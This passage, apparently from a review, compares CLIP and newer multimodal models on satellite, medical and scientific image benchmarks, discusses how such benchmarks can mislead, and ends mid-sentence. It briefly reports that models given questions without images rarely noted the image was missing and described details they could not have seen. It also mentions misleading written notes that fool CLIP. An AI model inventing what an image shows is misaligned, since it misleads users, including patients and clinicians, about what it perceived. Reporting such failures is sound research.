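CLIP ViT-L/14 loses 41.2 points on PatchCamelyon, and this loss is the hardest to divide by cause. At least 14.0 points are due to the model, because BiomedCLIP avoids those errors without being given the labelling rule. Another 17.0 points separate BiomedCLIP from the network that Veeling and colleagues trained on labelled patches. That network could learn both the rule and the appearance of tumour tissue from its examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap. The trained network also makes the errors behind the last 10.2 points, which may come from patches too small or too difficult for any model to classify reliably.

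## How current multimodal models do on specialised images

Nearly all the failures described so far are from CLIP-type models. Multimodal language models such as Gemini and GPT are much larger, learn from more kinds of data and can use a written explanation of each class, so they might do better on specialised images. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. These models beat CLIP modestly on EuroSAT and beat dedicated tools on some medical tasks, but small networks trained on labelled images still do better on skin lesions and on most tests of tissue and cells.

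### EuroSAT

In *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning*, a team at Google gave Gemini 2.5 (2025) ordinary colour images from EuroSAT and a numbered list of the ten classes. Gemini chose the right class for 66.3% of them, compared with 59.6% for the best version of CLIP, so it made about a sixth fewer errors. Gemini's accuracy is still below the roughly 75% that a simple classifier on CLIP's features reaches with ten labelled images per class.

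The team then gave Gemini information that a colour photograph leaves out. Sentinel-2 also measures infrared light, so they turned combinations of its bands into five extra pictures. One shows a standard vegetation index:

$$\mathrm{NDVI}=\frac{\text{near-infrared}-\text{red}}{\text{near-infrared}+\text{red}}$$

Healthy leaves reflect far more near-infrared light than red. The vegetation index is the difference between the two divided by their sum, so a pixel that reflects 50% of the near-infrared and 10% of the red has an index of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Water usually scores below zero. A colour scale turns these values into a picture in red, yellow and green. Other pictures highlight open water and moisture. The prompt lists the bands used to make each picture and some of their uses.

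With all six pictures, accuracy rose to 69.1%. Gemini had trained only on ordinary colour images, so it used an unfamiliar kind of picture without further training. However, the pictures and the explanation changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The extra bands also didn't fix every error. Gemini mistook one pasture for a sea or lake in the colour image, and for annual crops when it had all six pictures.

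The prompt may have lowered Gemini's score because it used run-together class names such as "SeaLake" and required an option number with no other text. A stricter ban on reasoning lowered MedGemma's score on tissue patches by about 20 points, but the effect on Gemini 2.5 may have been smaller because it can reason before it writes its answer.

### Other satellite tests

Newer satellite tests cover much more than ten land-use classes. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 28 tasks, most of them multiple-choice with two to six options. Some of the images come from China's Jilin-1 satellites and had not been public before, so the models are less likely to have trained on them. The table shows four general models from 2024 and 2025, and GeoRSCLIP, the CLIP-type model specialised for satellite images.

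| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B | GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 89.3% | 82.8% | 85.0% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
| Scenes with man-made objects | 65.8% | 71.3% | 66.4% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| Detailed types, such as aircraft models | 51.6% | 63.4% | 48.3% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| Counting objects | 33.8% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 28.6% |
| Measuring areas and distances | 33.7% | 12.6% | 23.2% | 17.4% | 10.5% |

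The land-cover scores are much higher than Gemini's on EuroSAT, but the land-cover task is probably easier. The model chooses from a short list, and the classes include forests, glaciers, bare land and volcanic areas, which look less alike than EuroSAT's two types of crops.

GeoRSCLIP had the highest scene score of all 19 models, so a general language model isn't always the best choice even without training examples. However, many of the scene images come from public datasets, and a specialised model is more likely to have trained on those.

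Fu and colleagues also asked the questions without showing the images. Several chat models specialised for satellite images scored almost as well as they did with the images, so they must have been relying on the wording of the questions and options. General models usually lost more accuracy without the images, as expected if they were using them.

The weakest results in the table are for measurement. *SQuID* (Massih, Cosatto and Min, 2026) examines this in more detail, with 2,000 questions about such things as the area of forest in hectares or the number of buildings within 100 metres of water. The images are sharp, with each pixel covering 0.3 to 1 metre of ground, and a numerical answer counts as correct if it falls within a set range.

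GPT-5 (2025) scored 28.1%, the highest of any model that worked directly from the image without training on the task. The researchers used its minimal reasoning setting, so it might score higher with more reasoning. But random guessing on the 325 yes-or-no questions would alone add about 8 points to the total score. Doubling the width of the accepted ranges raised GPT-5's score only to 33.9%, so most of its errors were not near misses.

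GPT-5 was more accurate when it wrote a short program for each question instead of processing the image itself. In Massih and colleagues' test, the program called separate networks that label every pixel as forest, water, building and so on, then calculated the answer from those labels. This raised accuracy to 42.0%. On the 1,950 questions for which the correct pixel labels were available, using them instead of the networks' labels raised accuracy from 42.2% to 82.6%. GPT-5 could therefore work out the right calculation for most of these questions, and the main difficulty was finding where each thing was in the image.

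It is less clear why models do poorly when they measure directly from the image. A typical image encoder divides a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid, which may blur boundaries too much for accurate measurement. Alternatively, the encoder may preserve enough detail, but the model may not have learned to use it. Training helps whichever explanation is right. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 16.1% to 40.7% after training on about 76,000 similar questions, though it may partly have learned which answers are common.

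People find these questions hard too. Ten trained researchers answered 50 of them, and 62.6% of their individual answers fell within the accepted range around the group's consensus. The 13 AI systems tested on the same questions scored between 12% and 46%.

### Hard radiology cases

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with doctors on 50 difficult scans. The set contains 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays, one image per case. Two radiologists selected cases that had a single clear diagnosis and could be diagnosed without other tests. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

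| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (August 2025) | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 (August 2025) | 23% |
| Grok-4 (August 2025) | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 1% |

The models' scores are averages over three runs. They are imprecise because there are only 50 cases, and the paper's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 20% to 42%. The gap between the models and the radiologists is much larger than the width of that interval.

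Unlike zero-shot classification, this task provides no list of options. A reader has to notice the abnormality and know the name of what may be a rare disease. Some of GPT-5's errors were visual. In one case it missed a swelling at the end of the tube from the kidney to the bladder and reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal. In another it identified a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocation of the wrong joint. These descriptions come from the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

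More reasoning time made almost no difference to GPT-5's score. Through OpenAI's API, the model scored 25% on the low and medium reasoning settings and 26% on high, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. Extra reasoning may help little if the model has already misread the image.

The scores are weak evidence about routine radiology, because Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and a doctor would normally know the patient's history and see more than one image.

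Scores on the test have risen quickly. CRASH Lab, which ran the original study, reports in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in November 2025 on the same cases with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 29% three months earlier.

It is doubtful whether Gemini 3.0 Pro surpassed the trainees. The original paper gives the trainees' overall score as 45%, but their listed scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays average 56% when weighted by the number of cases. (The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 30%, which matches its overall score.) Gemini 3.0 Pro scored between these two figures for the trainees, and more than 30 points below the radiologists.

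A second version of the test also scores how well a model's stated confidence reflects its chance of being wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases, and experts still did better than the best of 16 AI models, with 988.7 of 2,000 possible points against 758. These totals are not accuracies, so they can't be compared with the first version's percentages.

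### Two hundred skin lesions

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 skin lesions in October 2026. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. For each lesion, the models saw an ordinary close-up and a picture taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. They chose from six diagnoses or answered "unsure".

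Lynch compared them with Inception v3, an image network that Google published in 2015. It had first learned from everyday photographs, and Lynch trained it further on 68,011 labelled skin images, which took about twenty minutes. He removed all pictures of the test lesions, and of the patients who had them, from the training data. The table shows how many lesions each model diagnosed correctly.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
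|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (can become cancer) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

Both language models scored above the 25% they would get by always answering "mole". But the old network got about 40 more lesions right, a gap too large to be due to chance. The differences on single diagnoses are less certain. On melanoma, for example, the network got only two more lesions right than Claude Fable 5.1.

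GPT-6 Astra identified every basal cell carcinoma, but it gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions. Two thirds of those answers were wrong, and 14 of the lesions were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 diagnosed actinic keratosis 53 times, although there were only 20 cases. CLIP-type models also predict some classes far too often. When Lynch counted a correct second choice as well, the language models got 134 and 138 lesions right and the network 173. The models' second choice was often the right diagnosis, so correcting their bias towards certain answers might recover some of the lost accuracy.

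The comparison favours the network because it learned from tens of thousands of labelled images, while the language models got no examples. The training images came from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which also released the test images. The result is therefore good evidence about which tool works better on such images, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would do worse with the same training.

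The lesions were also harder to classify than those a doctor sees on an average day, because even the harmless ones had worried someone enough to remove them. Lynch used a single prompt with default settings and gave the models no patient history, so other set-ups could produce different scores.

EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* describes a separate study that gives a rough idea of how well people do. Dermatologists with more than ten years of experience classified 74.2% of lesions correctly, compared with 72.2% for PanDerm, a model built for dermatology, and 56.7% for an older type of network. These figures can't be compared directly with Lynch's because the lesions were different.

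### Tissue patches and blood cells

*Evaluating Cell Type Inference in Vision Language Models Under Varying Visual Context* (2025) tested general models on six sets of cell and tissue images, including a two-class tumour set much like PatchCamelyon but with bladder tissue. Singhal and Singhal compared these models with a small network that they trained separately on each set, usually with at least 6,000 images per class. They also tried giving the general models one labelled example of each class in the prompt.

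| Test | Classes | Trained network | GPT-4.1, no examples | GPT-4.1, one example per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 4 | 71.1% | 76.6% | 92.0% |
| Bladder tissue, tumour or not | 2 | 96.0% | 50.2% | 63.7% |
| Grade of bladder tumour | 3 | 99.0% | 36.0% | 59.5% |
| Unstained blood and breast cells | 3 | 88.7% | 34.7% | 32.3% |
| Cells from many tissues | 5 | 55.2% | 27.1% | 43.5% |
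| Bone marrow cells | 10 | 77.9% | 35.3% | 48.9% |

Without seeing any examples, GPT-4.1 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) both outperformed the trained network on white blood cells. Gemini scored 72.3%, and 86.6% with one example per class. The network was a weak baseline here, possibly because it had less training data for this set, but 92.0% from four labelled images is still a strong result. We can't assume that CLIP's typical failures occur on every kind of microscope image.

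On the bladder images, by contrast, GPT-4.1 scored 50.2%, when guessing would score 50%. That is no better than CLIP's result on PatchCamelyon, although the images differ. The answer format may have lowered this score too, because the prompt limited answers to one or two words.

The trained network's scores on bladder tissue are probably too high, especially for tumour grade. All the bladder patches came from three slides, each from a different patient and with a different grade, so the network could do very well by learning each slide's colouring. Its 99.0% score doesn't show that it could grade a new patient's tumour.

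Giving GPT-4.1 one example per class raised its score by 13 to 24 points on five of the six tests. On the sixth, a set of unstained cells, it stayed at chance. Singhal and Singhal note that the general models tended to do better on sets with larger images, but the sets also differ in what they show, so image size may not be the reason.

General models can beat tools built for pathology on a simpler task, separating the tissue on a slide from the empty glass around it, which software has to do before any diagnosis. Dedicated tools are trained mostly on slides with the standard pink and purple stain, known as H&E, and can fail on others. Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology* that telling tissue from background depends on ordinary colour and texture, which a general model should already be able to recognise.

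They tested this on 75 slides of kidney tissue, 25 for each of three stains. The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the area $A$ marked by the software matches the area $B$ marked by people:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

The Dice score is 1 when two areas match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. If each area covers 100 squares and they share 80, the score is (2 × 80)/(100 + 100), or 0.8.

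| Stain | Best dedicated tool | Qwen3-VL-8B, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elastica van Gieson | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Jones silver | 0.775 | 0.858 |
| H&E (the standard stain) | 0.870 | 0.843 |

Qwen3-VL averaged higher than the dedicated tool on both of the less common stains but lower on the standard stain. Its advantage was statistically significant for Elastica van Gieson but not for Jones silver ($p=0.542$). The dedicated tool's scores on Jones silver varied widely between slides, so a few bad failures may account for most of the difference in averages.

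The model also needed a multi-step procedure. It first found the tissue in a small overview of the slide, then colour-based software narrowed down the area, and finally the model classified individual patches. On 32 especially difficult slides, a smaller version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.107 when it classified every patch on the slide. Narrowing the area first raised this to 0.520, and adding one example each of tissue and background raised it to 0.812. The procedure does not explain the whole result, because Qwen3-VL-8B still found more of the tissue on all three stains when Jain and colleagues gave the dedicated tool the same narrowed-down area.

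### Finding objects from names, examples and instructions

The tasks discussed so far usually involve one label for the whole image. In object detection, a model must also draw a box around each object. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) collected 100 detection datasets for *Roboflow100-VL*, including medical scans, aerial images and factory parts, with objects that are uncommon in web data. They favoured classes that are hard to recognise from the name alone, such as "DIP" and "MCP", which are abbreviations for finger joints.

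The measure is average precision, scored from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The score combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of objects the model finds. It is much stricter than classification accuracy, so a score of 15 doesn't mean that the model recognises 15% of the objects.

To help the models, the researchers gave them written instructions, pictures containing ten labelled examples of each class, or both. They instead trained GroundingDINO, a detection model, on those examples.

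| Model and help | All 100 datasets | Medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, class names only | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions and examples | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, class names only | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, instructions | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, instructions and examples | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| GroundingDINO, class names only | 15.7 | 2.1 |
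| GroundingDINO, trained on the examples | 33.3 | 17.9 |

On medical images, every model failed almost completely when given only the class names. The paper's summary reports scores below 2% for Qwen2.5-VL and GroundingDINO, although GroundingDINO's average in the full results is slightly above 2%.

Putting instructions and examples in the prompt helped Qwen a little and apparently made Gemini worse. The drop is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's score with class names as 5.6 instead of 13.3. If 5.6 is right, instructions made hardly any difference to Gemini. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that the language models had learned detection with rigid prompts and could not make good use of the extra text.

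Training on the same ten examples more than doubled GroundingDINO's overall score and raised its medical score more than eightfold. In a competition on 20 of the datasets, the best team scored 50.1, compared with 33.3 for the trained GroundingDINO. A handful of examples can teach a model a lot about unfamiliar images, but in this test only by changing the model's parameters.

One example per class in the prompt helped a great deal in the blood-cell test, but there GPT-4.1 only had to decide which example a new cell resembled. A detector also has to find every object and place a box around it. The scoring also puts language models at a disadvantage, because average precision ranks boxes by confidence and the models don't normally give a confidence for each box. Their low scores partly reflect trouble with detection itself, as well as any trouble recognising the objects.

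### Scientific images examined with tools

The strongest models of late 2026 do fairly well on scientific images when they can work on them step by step. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) contains 161 questions about images such as gels, plasmid digests and molecular structures. Models can run code, enlarge or crop an image and measure parts of it before answering. Each model answers each question three times and gets credit for it only if all three answers are correct.

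In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%. The three-run rule makes these scores lower than ordinary accuracies. GPT-6 Astra solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, so it got roughly 12% of them right in only one or two runs. Its average accuracy in a single run must be between $63+12/3=67\%$ and $63+2\times12/3=71\%$. Kimi K3.1 Pro also solved about three quarters at least once but scored only 45%, because its answers varied more from run to run.

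The models used the tools differently on a question about the molecular weight of a faint protein spot labelled 22, which can be read from a scale beside the image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image and correctly answered 40–50 kDa. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the spot and the scale marks, then calculated about 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the image but wrongly answered 50–70 kDa, probably because it used the height of the printed label instead of the spot's.

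VIALS-AA differs from zero-shot classification in what a model has to know. In the protein question, the picture includes the scale, so a careful reader can work out the answer. Images of skin lesions and tissue patches have no printed information that indicates the diagnosis, so the model must already know what each disease looks like. Enlarging the picture can't supply that knowledge. This may be why GPT-6 Astra does well on VIALS-AA but correctly named only 42% of the skin lesions, although the two tests also differ in images, settings and scoring.

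### Handwritten digits

The satellite and medical tests contain no handwritten digits, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome CLIP's trouble with MNIST. All three models in the protein example found the printed label "22", but that doesn't settle the question because CLIP could also read clean printed text. A useful test would give a multimodal language model all ten digits as options and compare its accuracy with the 92.5% that logistic regression achieves on raw pixels.

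## What the failures imply for claims of general visual competence

People who call a vision model "general" can mean different things. CLIP's failures on satellite images, digits and tissue patches count against some of these meanings more than others, so it helps to separate three claims:

- Web coverage: the model handles most of what pictures on the web show.
- Unfamiliar images: the model handles kinds of image that its pretraining data did not contain.
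- Quick learning: the model can learn a new kind of image from a few examples or written instructions.

A model can be competent on one kind of image without being competent on others. A model trained on a broad range of web images can sort holiday photographs, but that gives a hospital no reason to expect it to read tissue slides.

### What the failures count against

The argument against web coverage is that CLIP fails on some subjects that are common on the web and that a model with good coverage would recognise. Handwritten digits like MNIST's and satellite images are weak evidence for this, because both are scarce in web data. Ordinary photographs provide better evidence, because CLIP did badly at reading house numbers and CLIP-type models are far worse than people at counting objects.

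These examples don't refute the claim, because it is only about most images on the web. On ImageNet, CLIP fails badly on only a small share of the classes, and the best newer models score about 85% overall. This evidence supports the claim for naming common objects in web photographs, but supports it much less for other tasks on the same kinds of photograph.

A surveillance experiment in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* shows how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the task. OpenAI's researchers wrote descriptions of 515 images from security cameras, such as "parking lot with white car", and gave CLIP at least six options per image. It chose correctly 91.8% of the time. When they added an option that was nearly right, such as a car of another colour, accuracy fell to 51.1%. CLIP chose the nearly right option for 40.7% of the images, which accounts for the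 whole drop. It did little better than chance at detecting small features, such as a person standing in a corner.

A single test can disprove the claim that a model handles unfamiliar images reliably, but only if the images were missing from pretraining, the class names and labels are clear, and the model still does badly. MNIST meets these conditions reasonably well, and CLIP made more errors on it than logistic regression on raw pixels. EuroSAT and PatchCamelyon are weaker cases because nobody has shown that such images were missing from pretraining, and some of the errors may come from unclear class names or PatchCamelyon's labelling rule.

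A linear probe on CLIP's features classifies MNIST almost perfectly. This supports a narrower claim than general visual competence, that the features remain useful on unfamiliar images if someone supplies labels. A user who has only the class names can't train such a probe.

The usual evidence that CLIP can handle unfamiliar images comes from variants of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels do much worse on these variants than on ImageNet, and Radford and colleagues found that CLIP reduced this gap by up to 75%. But CLIP models trained without drawings and paintings did far worse on such images, which suggests that much of CLIP's robustness comes from having similar images in its web training data.

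The zero-shot tests gave CLIP no examples to learn from, so its failures on them are not evidence against the claim that it learns quickly. That claim has to be tested separately.

### Averages and the choice of tests

Developers often support claims of generality with an average over many datasets, but an average can hide a complete failure. Suppose a model's accuracy on a two-class tumour test drops from 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average over 38 datasets, the number OpenCLIP uses, would fall by only 40/38, or about 1.1 points. A gain of two points on each of 20 photograph tests would cancel this out. *UniBench* reported each benchmark separately, so it could identify nine on which the typical model was close to chance.

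Claims of general competence also depend on which datasets are used to test the model. Radford and colleagues describe their 27 datasets as "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP's development and capabilities. Co-adaptation can happen without any training on the test images. Researchers try a design, check its scores and keep what works, so the model gradually comes to fit the tests. They may also prefer tests that show the model's strengths.

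Lucky scores are probably a small part of this problem. If researchers compared 100 equally good designs, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 5,000 validation images, the standard error of each score would be $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/5000}$, or 0.65 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 1.6 points, too high. A collection that leaves out subjects the model handles poorly could mislead users about the model's accuracy by far more.

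Radford and colleagues recommend creating new tests of broad zero-shot ability instead of reusing existing labelled datasets. They also say they are confident that CLIP is near chance on many other tasks. In 2021, they estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing power to match the best results overall. That estimate is of little use for any one test. For example, the newer model trained on Apple's filtered data was far better than CLIP at identifying aircraft but slightly worse on MNIST.

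### Progress on ImageNet and on other images

ImageNet accuracy is the other common evidence of general ability. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 image networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each of six datasets that other researchers had collected for practical purposes. They fitted a straight line to the results of the networks above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives the slope as the expected gain from ten extra points on ImageNet, with every dataset's measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

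| Dataset | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Protein patterns in cells | 2.9 |
| Animals photographed by wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | 0.0 |

The EuroSAT result is less striking than it looks because the networks already scored above about 98% after fine-tuning and had little room to improve.

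On diabetic eye disease, networks that did better on ImageNet stopped improving results well before the task reached its limit. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images added about 3 points on the table's scale, far more than switching to a better ImageNet network did. With this variation, larger images and extra training data, the older ResNet-50 scored 89.6, the same as a newer network, while a network from the winning competition entry scored 92.7.

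An earlier study had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on 12 other datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all 12 had been collected from the web. ImageNet accuracy may therefore show how well a network handles web images without being a good measure of broader ability. This doesn't explain every result, since the protein images look nothing like web photographs but showed the largest gain. The slopes are also uncertain because the points are widely scattered around most of the lines.

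All these networks learned from labelled images of each kind, so the study tests their features, not their ability to classify images from class names. But an experiment with CLIP suggests the same thing. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but it fell by 4.7 points on artistic versions of ImageNet's classes, by 3.8 on household objects in unusual positions, and by 2.8 on sketches. Part of what the classifier learned must have been specific to ImageNet's pictures.

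### Conflicting scores for satellite models

Tests in a specialised domain are only useful if different teams' results are comparable. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on models pretrained on satellite and aerial images. They found that the papers used 401 different benchmarks. Of the 143 papers they could compare, 50 used none of the ten most common benchmarks.

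The researchers then found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark with the same general method. The highest and lowest scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases and by at least 10 points in 18. CROMA, for example, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another at outlining cashew plantations. The largest gap was 45.2 points, for GPT-4o on a zero-shot test of aerial scenes.

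In half of the 252 cases, the scores differed by no more than 0.1 points, but papers sometimes copy scores from one another, so two matching scores may come from a single experiment. Some entries may also be wrong, because Corley and colleagues extracted the data with language models and checked only part of it by hand.

Teams that describe their method in the same words may have used different training and test images, satellite bands, class lists or prompts, so the large gaps don't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Scores for ordinary CLIP vary in the same way. Wang and colleagues' EuroSAT score for ViT-L/14 is about 21 points lower than that of Promponas and colleagues.

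Even when a new model really is better, the reason may be unclear. Of the 126 papers that named their pretraining data, 94 used a combination of data that no other paper used, and many also changed the model's design. Corley and colleagues also cite earlier work in which satellite models' apparent advantage over ordinary ImageNet networks shrank or vanished once image sizes and data were matched. A high score from a satellite model is therefore weak evidence that its design generalises better.

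### A comparison with untrained people

One objection to treating these failures as evidence against general visual competence is that untrained people would fail some of the tests too, as Radford and colleagues point out for tumour patches. Nobody concludes from this that people lack such competence.

The objection is convincing for tumour patches and rare diagnoses. It doesn't apply to digits, traffic signs or counting, which people without special training handle easily. Satellite images are in between, because EuroSAT's names for types of farmland would probably confuse some people.

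People also improve quickly once they see an example. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without searching the internet. Participants could answer "I don't know", which counted as wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with one sample picture of each breed, and again with two.

| Help given | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy when they chose a breed |
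|---|---|---|
| Breed names only | 53.7% | 69.7% |
| One picture per breed | 75.7% | 78.5% |
| Two pictures per breed | 75.7% | 79.2% |

Dividing the first accuracy by the second gives the approximate share of images for which people chose a breed. Seeing one picture per breed raised that share from 77% to 96%. Almost all of the improvement came from images people had been unsure about, so they had a good idea of what they didn't know.

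CLIP scored 93.5% on the same test from the names alone, a strong result for broad web training data. But people given a sample picture could combine it with the breed's name and everything they already knew about dogs, and CLIP had no comparable way to use an example. The paper's few-shot classifiers discard the class names, so with one example per class they do worse on average than zero-shot CLIP.

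This comparison is limited as evidence about unfamiliar images because the participants had seen cats and dogs all their lives and only had to learn which breed was which. The experiment doesn't show that one tissue patch per class would help them as much. They could also look back at the sample pictures, which CLIP's classifier could not do.

Newer models can use a class name and an example together. On most of the cell and tissue tests described earlier, one example per class helped GPT-4.1 about as much as it helped people classify pets. The tasks are too different to conclude that GPT-4.1 learns as well as people do, but evidently not all vision models share CLIP's difficulty with single examples.

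### Repairing CLIP by averaging weights

Further training can fix many of CLIP's failures, but ordinary fine-tuning tends to damage what the model could already do. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this damage. They fine-tuned CLIP on a task it did badly, then took a weighted average of its parameters before and after:

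$$\theta_{\text{patched}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. With $\alpha=0$ the result is the original CLIP, with $\alpha=1$ it is the fine-tuned model, and with $\alpha=0.5$ every parameter is halfway between its values in the two models. The researchers chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best combined accuracy on held-out images from the new task and from ImageNet. They kept the embeddings of the class sentences fixed during fine-tuning, so the patched model could still classify images into any list of class names.

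They applied this method separately to nine tasks, including EuroSAT, RESISC45, MNIST, traffic signs and the distance to the nearest car. CLIP ViT-L/14 gained 15 to 60 points on each and lost less than one point on ImageNet. A single model trained on all nine tasks came within 0.5 points of separate specialised models, on a measure that gives equal weight to ImageNet and the nine tasks.

Stopping the fine-tuning early or using smaller training steps produced trade-offs similar to those from averaging, but each setting required another training run. Averaging worked better on larger models, whose parameters change less during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small CLIP on the nine tasks one after another lowered combined accuracy by 4.6 points without averaging and raised it by 11 points with averaging.

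Some of the gains carried over to classes or datasets not used in fine-tuning. When Ilharco and colleagues trained the model on half of EuroSAT's classes, its accuracy on the other half rose from 79.9% to 87.2%. They also trained it on one dataset and tested it on a related one.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | MNIST | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| MNIST | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.6% | 68.9% |
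| RESISC45 | EuroSAT | 60.2% | 70.4% |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | 71.0% | 69.7% |

Training on house numbers, without any labelled handwritten digits, raised MNIST accuracy slightly above the 92.5% that logistic regression reaches on raw pixels. So a model doesn't always need examples of the exact kind of image it fails on. But the transfer is hard to predict, since training on RESISC45 improved accuracy on EuroSAT, while training on EuroSAT slightly reduced accuracy on RESISC45.

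Another experiment trained CLIP to recognise scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested it on scenes with 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy on these new numbers rose from 59% to over 99%. This test is easier than the original counting test because it has only three possible answers, but the model learned more than the specific numbers in its training data.

These results are weak evidence that CLIP can learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Each training run took 2,000 steps of 128 images, or 256,000 images counting repeats. That is one fifty-thousandth of the 12.8 billion images CLIP processed in pretraining, but far more than a handful of examples. The nine tasks also leave out PatchCamelyon, where CLIP's features themselves are weaker. Adding a skill to CLIP takes much less computation than retraining it from scratch, but somebody first has to identify the missing skill and label images for it.

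### Correct answers without the image

High scores can also overstate what a model sees. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks with the images removed. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

$$M = \frac{A_{\text{without images}}}{A_{\text{with images}}}$$

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range. The questions often contain enough information for a good guess, such as a patient's history or a set of answers with only one plausible option. The models rarely mentioned that the image was missing and instead described details they could not have seen.

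Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. The model had an advantage because it could learn the question writers' habits, but a test that a model can do well on without seeing the X-rays is not a good measure of skill at reading them.

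The share $M$ somewhat overstates the problem, because random guessing also gets some answers right. On four-option questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 25/80, or 31%, of that score by guessing. A model that answers correctly without the image may also still use the image when it has one.

Zero-shot classification is less vulnerable to this problem. The list of classes is the same for every image in EuroSAT or MNIST, so a model can't tell from the text which class is right. Without the image, it could do no better than always choosing the most common class.

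Text in a picture can still give a model a shortcut. CLIP may classify a cat as a dog if someone has stuck a note saying "dog" on it, and Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were more easily misled. They generated training images with incorrect words written on them and applied weight averaging. Accuracy on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes rose by 41 points, even though the training images showed different classes.

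### What a test report needs

Whatever it claims, a test report should give a separate score for each kind of image, with the chance level and a margin of error. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities*, tested ten models on 1,000 medical questions. Accuracy varied substantially between types of scan or image, while the differences among the best models were not statistically significant. For accuracy $A$ on $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin is roughly

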